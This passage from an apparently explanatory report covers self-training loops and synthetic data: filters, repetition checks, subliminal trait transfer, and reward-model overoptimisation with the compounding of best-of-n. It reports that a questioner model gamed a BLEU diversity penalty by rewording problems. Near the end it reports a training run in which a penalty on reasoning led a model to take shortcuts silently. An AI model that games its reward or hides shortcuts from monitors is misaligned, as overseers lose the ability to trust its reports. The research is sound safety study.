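| High tier | 59.5 | 11.40 |

No tier beat the starting model. The middle tier tied with it on benchmarks, and the low tier came close, so filtering may have prevented some of the damage from unfiltered text. On the second measure, all three tiers did slightly worse than no filter. The differences are small, and Nakamura and colleagues do not report how much they would vary if the experiment were repeated.

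Scores on individual tests moved in both directions despite the tie. The middle tier raised the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, from 81.3 to 82.3. It lowered the score on Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, from 29.0 to 28.1, and the other two tiers lowered it as well. One would expect this from a filter that selects for typical wording and cannot check facts, although a single run is weak evidence for it. The training settings probably did not cause the lack of improvement, since a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's training raised the 7B model's average to 60.6.

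Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter for only one round, on the 7B model, and a simple calculation suggests that little harm would be visible that early. If every loop falls in the low-perplexity tier, and each new model reproduces its training text exactly, then keeping that tier triples the share of loops each round. Loops that began as 1% of the output would make up 3% after one round and 81% after four. Keeping the middle tier would remove the loops at once. But if the ranking of texts stayed the same, four rounds would leave only the central 1% of the original output, and fluent errors unrelated to perplexity would be as common as at the start.

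## What do repetition and diversity checks miss?

Perplexity filters let repetitive text through, so developers often add a separate check for repetition. Most of these checks count matching words. They catch a generator that repeats itself word for word, but miss one that repeats itself in new words, asks the same kind of question every round, or stops writing about a subject altogether.

### How the usual checks count repetition

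An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, measure repetition within a text by the share of its n-grams that have already occurred in it:

rep-n = 1 − (distinct n-grams / all n-grams)

Duplicate removal drops any text in a dataset that matches another exactly or almost exactly. BLEU, a score designed for grading machine translations, measures partial overlap between two texts. It finds the share of one text's n-grams that also occur in the other, for n from 1 to 4, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares, with a deduction if the first text is shorter.

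Suppose a generator gets stuck and writes "The bridge closed because the river flooded" five times. A slightly more varied generator might write this instead:

"The bridge closed because the river flooded. Flooding on the river forced the bridge to shut. High water meant that nobody could drive across. Traffic stopped when the river burst its banks. So the flood cut off the only way over."

| Measure | One sentence five times | Five paraphrases |
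|---|---|---|
| Repeated two-word sequences (rep-2) | 79% | 8% |
| Repeated four-word sequences (rep-4) | 78% | 0% |

The second passage adds almost no information after its first sentence, yet its rep-2 looks normal. A training set that Li, Lan and colleagues built from Wikipedia articles had an average rep-2 of 10.3%, though longer texts tend to repeat more. BLEU also misses the problem if the five sentences are five separate outputs. Because no two of them share a three-word sequence, BLEU's geometric mean is zero, or close to zero in versions that smooth the counts.

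Literal loops are still common enough to be worth catching. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen open models short openings such as "Actually," without the usual chat formatting, and collected 256,000 outputs of up to 4,096 tokens. They counted an output as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and the repeated part made up at least 5% of the text. By this rule 6.8% of outputs were degenerate, ranging from 1.9% for the DeepSeek family to 10.3% for Qwen. The rule catches only exact repeats, so counting paraphrased loops would raise these figures. Ordinary prompts probably produce fewer loops of either kind.

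The position and length of a loop also affect which checks find it. In Qwen's degenerate outputs, the repetition began after 6,314 characters on average, so a check that reads only the opening would miss most of it. The repeated phrase averaged 250 characters, or about 40 English words, which is long enough that it would barely raise another common score, the count of words that already occurred in the previous 16. More than 96% of the loops continued until the model ran out of tokens, so an output that hits the length limit may contain a loop.

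Models tend to amplify repetition left in their training data. Li, Lan and colleagues sorted text by rep-2 and trained a separate GPT-2 on each portion. Models trained on more repetitive portions produced more repetitive output, and the output had more than ten times the repetition of the training text. The effect was milder in Llama 2, where rep-2 was 15% after fine-tuning on data with 5.5% and 54% after fine-tuning on data with 10.3%. These are old models, and the GPT-2 models always chose the most probable next word, which encourages loops. The training text was good human writing, so a developer can't solve the problem by setting a very low cutoff without losing good text.

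### A penalty that rewarded rewording

Repetition across outputs matters most when a model writes its own training questions. R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues published in 2025, starts with two copies of one model, a questioner that writes maths problems and a solver that answers them. The solver attempts each question several times. If s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer, the questioner's reward is

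min(s, 1 − s) − (size of the question's group / size of the batch)

The first term peaks when half the solver's attempts agree, on the assumption that such questions are hard but solvable. The second term penalizes repetition. R-Zero groups the questions in a batch by BLEU similarity and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. The solver then trains on questions where roughly 30% to 80% of its attempts agreed, using its most common answer as the pseudo-label, an answer treated as correct although nobody has checked it.

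The penalty depends on BLEU putting similar questions in the same group. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, had a stronger model sort 200 of R-Zero's fifth-round questions by the mathematical task they set. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, and BLEU had split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills a fifth of a batch, each of its questions loses 0.2 when they form one group, but only about 0.009 when they are split evenly into 22. The questioner can therefore keep almost all of its reward by rewording one kind of problem.

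*R-Diverse* (Li, He et al., 2026) followed R-Zero over five rounds. R-Zero's repetition penalty fell steadily, as if the questions were getting more varied. But the questions became more similar, both to those from earlier rounds and to others from the same round, when measured by how one would solve them. GPT-4o compared new questions with their three closest predecessors, and the share it labelled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

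Those percentages are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" and to count any two problems that use the same core technique as duplicates. The pool of earlier questions also grows every round, making close matches easier to find. But pool size can't be the whole explanation, because the share fell from 59% to 53% when Li, He and colleagues changed the penalty, even though the pool grew the same way.

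Their examples of reworded duplicates are less convincing. Two of them ask about arranging the letters of "MATHEMATICS" and share a run of 14 words. The BLEU score between these two is about 0.7, so a check with a cutoff of 0.5 would have grouped them. The 22 groups that Li, Huang and colleagues found are better evidence that BLEU fails in practice.

### R-Diverse: comparing skills and remembering past rounds

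R-Zero's penalty covers only the current batch, so the questioner can return to an old favourite in every round at no extra cost. R-Diverse stores the questions from all rounds that pass the 30% to 80% filter, and subtracts a second penalty from the reward:

½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Both similarities are between the new question and the stored ones, and negative brackets count as zero. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.35 would lose 0.25, half of the largest possible reward. The highest similarity catches near-copies, while the average discourages questions in areas the questioner has already covered heavily, even if they don't copy any particular question.

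R-Diverse also replaces BLEU with a similarity measure based on code. A coding model translates each question into a short Python function that takes the numbers as inputs and uses names like x and y in place of apples or rabbits. An encoder then turns each function into a vector, and the cosine similarity between two vectors measures how alike the questions are. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits should then score as similar to one about cars and wheels. R-Diverse also takes 30% of the solver's training questions from the store to keep the solver from losing old skills.

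Li, He and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, an open model family, and averaged the scores on seven maths benchmarks.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, best round | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, round 5 | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, round 1 | 49.0 | 54.2 |
| R-Diverse, round 3 | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, round 5 | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round, while the smaller R-Zero model ended almost where it started. More than half of R-Diverse's gain came in the first round, before it had any past questions to compare against. On the smaller model, removing the memory component lowered the score by 3.0 points, and removing the skill-based measure lowered it by 2.1.

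The advantage was much smaller when other researchers tested the method. In re-runs on Qwen3-4B by Li, Huang and colleagues, the best of five rounds averaged 49.1 for R-Zero and 49.8 for R-Diverse, a lead of 0.7 points instead of 3.5. They had to rebuild R-Diverse from its published description and were comparing it with a method of their own, so their results may understate its performance. Scores from the best round also don't show how long the gains last, and lasting gains are R-Diverse's main claimed advantage.

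### Novelty from the solver's point of view

In *OCNR* (2026), Lee, Nam and colleagues argue that variety matters less than whether a problem is new to the solver. They train a detector to recognise problems like those the solver has already trained on, and give the questioner a higher reward for problems that look unfamiliar. They report that this prevented the usual decline and consistently improved results on maths and coding benchmarks. In re-runs by Li, Huang and colleagues, *OCNR* scored 49.6, between R-Zero and R-Diverse.

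The detector uses the solver's own internal representation of each problem, so it needs no coding model. But unlike R-Diverse's coding model and encoder, which are fixed, that representation changes as the solver trains, which makes the detector vulnerable to drift. The version of the detector that Li, Huang and colleagues built also has only one centre and scores problems by their distance from it, which may be too crude for a solver that has trained on several unrelated kinds of problem.

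Li, Huang and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, keeps no record of past rounds. It uses a frozen copy of the starting model to judge whether a question is the same type as any of K others drawn at random from the batch. If a share p of the batch is of that type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)^K. With K = 8, a type that makes up 10% of the batch passes 43% of the time, and one that makes up 30% passes 6% of the time. In R-Zero, the five most common types grew from 17% of the training questions in round one to 69% in round five. With R-Quest, the top five made up 24% in round five.

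Making the check stricter by doubling K to 16 reduced repetition further, but maths scores stayed below those for K = 8 throughout. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter check also rejected harder versions of familiar problems, which the solver could still have learned from.

Invalid questions contributed more to the collapse than repetition did. R-Quest trains its solver to reject invalid questions, such as those with contradictory conditions. When Li, Huang and colleagues removed this training but kept the novelty check, scores collapsed late in a ten-round run. When they kept the training but removed the novelty check, scores declined only mildly and stayed above the starting model's. A batch of varied but unanswerable questions would pass any diversity check. Nakamura and colleagues also found that diversity measured with embeddings did not track performance.

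### Rare content can disappear without a single bad sample

The checks described so far are sample-level checks. They may compare an output with others, but each accepts, rejects or scores only that one output. A corpus-level check measures a property of the whole training set, such as how often a subject comes up, and some failures are visible only at that level.

Suppose each round trains a new generator on 10,000 outputs from the previous one, and the new generator mentions every fact at the same rate as those outputs. A fact that starts out in one output per 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from the first batch, in which case no later generator will mention it. The chance that it is gone rises to 73% after five rounds. For a fact that starts out in ten outputs per 10,000, the chance of being gone after five rounds is only 4%.

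The loss in this example doesn't depend on a filter making a mistake. Every output might be accurate, well written and different from the rest. A filter that accepts the rare fact less often than common ones, as a perplexity filter might, would speed up the loss. Generalisation and fresh human data can offset some of it. A sample-level check has no output to reject, so the gap can be found only by comparing the data with an outside reference, for example with a corpus-level drift monitor.

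### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that broke the format or mentioned the animal. A student model trained on the remaining numbers developed the same preference.

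Their explanation requires the teacher and student to start from the same parameters. In a simplified version, let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its preference. On any input, this change shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match those outputs by least squares takes a first step proportional to JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this step with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which is never negative. The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher, or at worst at right angles to that direction, whatever the inputs are about. The argument doesn't apply if the student starts from different parameters, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between independently initialised models.

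In a self-training loop, the generator is the teacher and its next version is the student. The two normally share a starting point, which is when the effect is strongest.

Later work shows that a shared start helps but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with variants of Pythia-160M. They measured how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did, and by how much.

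| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between unrelated models was usually tiny, although the largest gain in the last row was 61 points. Transfer can also grow with the amount of data. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), a Qwen model took on the identity of GPT and generated data, and the researchers removed all identity names from that data. After training on 100,000 samples, a student from Google's Gemma family ranked GPT first as its own identity. The paper concludes that a mismatch between models is not a reliable safeguard.

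Another experiment by Tang and colleagues shows why inspecting samples helps so little. They replaced every number in the training sequences with a random draw, preserving only how often the teacher had used each number. This removed any pattern within a sequence, but the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. Larger OLMo models acquired 5% to 36%. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore in the number frequencies across the whole set, which can't be seen in a single sequence.

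Ordinary prose can carry traits too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), Gisler, He and Qiu gave teacher models a preference for an animal, had them paraphrase sentences, and used a language model to screen the results for fidelity to the originals. Students trained on the paraphrases still picked up the preference, even when the sentences were hostile to the animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicated transfer through paraphrases with Llama-3.1-8B and traced it to a single direction in the model's internal activity.

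Testing the student for the teacher's trait after training may understate how much the student has changed. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a filter could remove the responsible data based on its influence instead of its meaning. The paper used gradients to estimate how much each sample or token contributed to a model's preference for an animal, in three models with three animals each. Removing whole samples worked well for some combinations, such as Qwen and dogs, and hardly at all for others. Masking individual tokens worked better.

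The best token-level results came from "divergence tokens", the tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would have written something else. These make up about a tenth of the data and are scattered across many samples, which may be why accepting or rejecting whole samples is too coarse. Finding them requires comparing the teacher with others that have different preferences, so a developer who doesn't know what trait to look for would struggle to find them.

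The effect may not be robust. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that it weakened or vanished when the system prompt, the standing instruction given to a model, differed between training and testing. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. But Tang and colleagues also observed transfer when they trained all of Pythia's parameters, so LoRA is not essential to the effect.

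The problem extends beyond harmless preferences. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Do traits grow from round to round?

A trait that survives each round does not necessarily get stronger. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy, then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if its score in the fourth cycle or later rose at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

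When the models wrote free-form documents and each new model trained on the previous model's documents, only 12 of 270 runs met this standard. Traits also mostly faded or stayed level when the models wrote chat responses. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. In one case, optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded with 26.

Most of the exceptions were also hard to reproduce. Roe and colleagues repeated several of the chat runs that had shown amplification, changing only the random seeds of the later cycles. Sycophancy grew again in five of ten attempts, and optimism in none. When they also retrained the first model, amplification disappeared. Amplification was somewhat easier to reproduce with documents.

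This is roughly what the selection arithmetic predicts. No filter favoured the trait in these runs, so outputs with and without it were equally likely to enter the training set, and f/g was one. Each new model was also trained from the original model, so the trait could pass from one model to the next only through the data.

Traits grew reliably when both conditions changed. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one more likely and the other less likely. They always favoured the latest model's response over the original model's, and continued training from the latest version. Optimism and mystical "bliss" then rose over successive cycles, in some runs to an extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing, even though the training still favoured recent outputs.

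These experiments used small datasets and only twelve test questions per trait, so they can't rule out a trait growing slowly in a large training run. In the document and chat runs, amplification usually made the text visibly worse, and one model ended up writing little except lucky emojis. The damage from preference training was less obvious. GPT-4o-mini still rated most of the optimistic responses as coherent, so a filter based on that score would have accepted them.

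## How does selection by a reward model go wrong?

A reward model scores every output, so it always ranks some above others. This can put steady pressure on a self-training loop, much like the preference training in Roe and colleagues' experiments. The ranking is usually sensible for outputs like those in the reward model's training data, but selection moves the generator away from such outputs.

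### Learning from comparisons

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a layer to a language model so that it returns a single number. They sample pairs of answers from the generator and ask people which answer in each pair is better. Training then fits the scores r to these choices with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time, and a three-point lead raises this to 95%. The loss for each comparison is −ln P, where P is the predicted probability of the answer that people chose, and these losses are averaged over the dataset. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score of 4 has no fixed meaning.

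A reward model's loss is averaged over answers from one generator, so kinds of answer that the generator rarely writes have almost no influence on the fit. In an example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), longer answers are always better in the training data, so a reward model may learn that length is good without limit. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

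Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not always help. Suppose quality rises with length up to 300 words and then falls, and the reward model can fit only a straight line. The best line slopes upward for a generator that writes 50 to 250 words, however many comparisons people supply, but downward for one that writes 350 to 550 words. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue more generally, in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that unless a reward model can represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the first generator is usually not the best fit for later ones.

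Developers usually test a reward model by holding back some comparisons and checking how often the model predicts them correctly. This test misses the problem because those comparisons come from the same generator as the training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that accuracy on held-out comparisons cannot guarantee good results once a generator has been optimised against the reward model's scores.

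### Measuring the damage with a stand-in for people

The reward model's own score rises during selection whether or not the answers improve, so measuring the damage requires a separate evaluation of a very large number of answers. Human labels would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a generator against each proxy and scored the generator's answers with the gold model.

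They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the generator writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores update the generator itself. For both, Gao and colleagues measured distance from the starting generator by KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new outputs, in units called nats. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

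best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The starting generator has a score of zero. Roughly, α reflects how much early optimisation helps and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Setting the slope to zero shows that the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/2β, and it is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted well when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

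Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

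Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs that lie outside the proxy's training distribution, where its scores are less and less related to quality. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, on average by half as much.

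One of their examples also shows the method's limits. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy had 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A definition of a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A definition of a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

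Scores for a single prompt are noisier than the averages plotted in the curves, but the gold model still ranked the pothole above the sponge, so it also makes mistakes. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labeller, but not any gap between the labeller and what people want.

All of these models belong to the GPT-3 generation, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the generator directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fit those results, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

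### Five rounds of best-of-4 equal one round of best-of-1,024

Gao and colleagues' best-of-n results come from a single round of selection, but they also apply to a loop. Let F(x) be the probability that an answer from the starting generator scores below x, and assume that no two answers tie. The best of n answers scores below x only if all n do, which has probability F(x)^n. If the next generator reproduces the selected answers exactly, its scores follow F^n. Selecting the best of n again gives (F^n)^n, or F^(n²), and after k rounds the result is

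F(x)^(n^k)

This is the distribution for a single round of best-of-n^k. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) states the same identity and uses it to train models efficiently.

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting generator is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for best-of-4. Five rounds of best-of-4 amount to best-of-1,024, which has a divergence of 5.9 nats, and each further round adds about 1.4 nats. The table also illustrates, with invented numbers, a flaw that begins in 0.1% of answers and always gets the highest score, and the true score under Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.3.

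| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | KL from start (nats) | Share with the flaw | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 0.64 | 0.4% | 0.61 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 0.80 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 3.2 | 6% | 0.83 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 4.5 | 23% | 0.77 |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | 5.9 | 64% | 0.66 |

Few developers would choose best-of-1,024 without worrying about the reward model's errors, whereas best-of-4 sounds mild. Over repeated rounds, however, selection pressure grows exponentially, while the number of samples grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Five rounds of best-of-4 can therefore select as strongly as a single round of best-of-1,024, and developers are unlikely to notice this from the amount of sampling, which is 20 samples in total for each answer kept per round instead of 1,024.

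Again assuming exact copying, a filter that only accepts or rejects has its full effect in the first round. Best-of-n continues to have an effect in later rounds because it discards three out of four answers each time, even when all four would have won easily in the round before.

Sessa and colleagues treat the compounding as an advantage, since a developer can keep n small and stop when the model is good enough. They also warn that too large an n leads to overoptimisation. In their analysis, best-of-n is equivalent to preference tuning with a penalty of weight 1/(n − 1) for moving away from the starting model. With best-of-4, that weight falls from 1/3 after one round to 1/1,023 after five. The reward in this equivalence is roughly the logarithm of an answer's percentile. Because it depends only on rank, an answer that the reward model wildly overrates has no more influence than one that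 narrowly comes first. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit. It would not help against the flaw in the table, because answers with that flaw always rank first.

Real loops differ from the derivation in several ways. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, and the actual divergence can be much lower when a few answers are common. If the highest-scoring answer already makes up a quarter of the output, no amount of selection can raise the KL divergence above ln 4, or 1.4 nats. A real generator also copies its training data imperfectly. Finally, the identity holds only while the reward model stays frozen, so it doesn't apply to iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), which retrains the reward model on fresh feedback.

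*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between two conflicting rewards from round to round, to avoid the loss of diversity that Ferbach and colleagues proved for a single reward. But if both rewards overrate the same kind of bad answer, alternating between them would still make that kind of answer more common.

### Reweighting old comparisons

If a reward model goes wrong because its training data came from an earlier generator, one remedy is to make the old data resemble the current generator's output. Ackermann and colleagues do this without collecting any new labels. They give each old comparison a weight:

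w = (current probability of answer A / original probability of A) × (current probability of B / original probability of B)

Reweighting gives more weight to pairs that the current generator would be likely to write and less to the others. With enough data, a reward model trained this way converges to the best fit for the current generator. In a toy problem with a two-dimensional action in place of text, the original reward model became inaccurate as training moved away from the starting point, and true performance rose at first and then fell. Reweighting made the reward model more accurate near the current position, and after two corrections, training came close to the best possible result.

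For language models, Ackermann and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained generators to summarise Reddit posts and refitted the reward model used in training after every 100,000 samples. With the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia, the gold model scored the generator's summary above the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard reinforcement learning and 73.6% of the time when they had reweighted the data twice, averaged over three runs. On a chatbot task with a Qwen model, the gain was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.5% in a single run.

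It is less clear how much of this gain came from the weights, because the method also changes the KL penalty to keep the generator near its most recent version instead of the original. Ackermann and colleagues tested this change separately in single runs on the summarisation task.

| Training method | Win rate against reference summaries |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 59.6% |
| Original reward model, new KL penalty | 67.5% |
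| Full method, data reweighted once | 68.6% |
| Full method, data reweighted twice | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the total improvement. The first reweighting adds only another 1.1 points, less than the usual variation between runs.

The weights were also very weak in practice. Exact weights vary enormously because the probability of a long answer is a product of hundreds of token probabilities. To keep a few comparisons from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their main experiments. That turns a weight of one million into 1.014, so the reward model trained on almost the same data mix as before. Stronger weights, with powers up to 0.03, did no better, though every setting beat standard training.

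Exact weights soon become unreliable in the best-of-4 loop. By a common rule of thumb, N weighted examples are worth about N divided by the average of w². For a pair of answers under best-of-n, that average is (n²/(2n − 1))². Starting from 90,000 comparisons, the number in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the data are worth about 17,000 after one round, 1,300 after two, 87 after three, and less than a single comparison after five. Two rounds therefore take the data below the roughly 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues' proxies needed to do much better than chance.

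If the generator starts writing a kind of answer that appears in none of the old comparisons, reweighting them cannot show whether people like it. The method also requires the original generator's probability for every answer in the data, which developers who buy or download comparisons may not have.

A carefully calibrated reward can stay accurate through some drift, at least over short runs. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B using a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked 25,600 of the model's answers against an answer key. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, and the probabilities continued to separate right answers from wrong ones well. This may not hold for longer runs or for open-ended writing, which is harder to judge than questions with definite answers.

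### Creature words in ChatGPT

A small error in a reward model can noticeably change a generator. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), if a bias adds Δr to the reward for one kind of answer, ideal preference tuning with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of that kind of answer by e^(Δr/λ). With λ = 0.05, the default in Ackermann and colleagues' code, a bias of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 7.4. In a Bradley–Terry comparison, the same bias would raise the predicted share of people choosing that kind of answer only from 50% to 52.5%, so it would be hard to spot in the preference data. The paper notes that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real systems.

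A widely used product has shown the same kind of problem, though there are no figures for the size of the bias. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

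With GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins increased further, and OpenAI traced many of them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions asked for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

The instructions explained part of the difference. To look for other causes, OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the audited datasets. A reward with no preference would do so in about half.

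This comparison doesn't show that the words themselves raised the score, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was for playfulness. But selection amplifies anything that tends to accompany a high score, whether or not it caused the score.

The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training in samples without those instructions. The company concluded that the habit had transferred, and proposed that a feedback loop was involved, in which outputs containing the words enter the fine-tuning data of later models. The evidence is stronger for some steps of this loop than for others.

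| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The reward favours outputs with creature words | Measured, in 76.2% of audited datasets |
| Mentions rise during training, with and without the Nerdy instructions | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward causes the rise without the instructions | Inferred from the parallel increase |
| Outputs with these words enter later fine-tuning data | Partly measured: a search of GPT-5.5's data found many examples, but OpenAI gives no count and doesn't say how many came from earlier models |
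| These examples make the next model use the words more | Inferred |

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop alone is weak evidence about whether the underlying habit had weakened, because the personality had been responsible for two thirds of the mentions. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

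The fine-tuning data may explain this increase, but so may the faulty reward. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause, so that reward may still have been in use. OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples but otherwise in the same way, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. To suppress the habit in GPT-5.5, it added an instruction to Codex, its coding agent. The search of the fine-tuning data had also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A word filter works well once someone knows which words to look for, but OpenAI learned about the problem from complaints and a researcher's hunch, because no evaluation score had dropped.

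### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

A reward can also train a generator to hide a fault from the filter. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, but a model can also avoid the penalty by not mentioning the hacking in its reasoning.

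*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes details of a training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not train any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. Over the course of training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

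If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, the number it took silently roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about 10%. Anyone judging the run by the wording of the reasoning would have seen a great improvement.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer an input to the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the comparison covers only two runs. The increase in shortcuts is harder to attribute to the penalty, because reinforcement learning often produces more of them without one.

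## What happens when a model judges its own output?

A reward model needs thousands of comparisons, and human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers have a language model compare or grade the answers instead. This judge is often the generator or a closely related model. Training can then continue for any number of rounds without human labels, but mistakes the generator and judge share will go uncorrected.

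### From written principles to self-assigned scores

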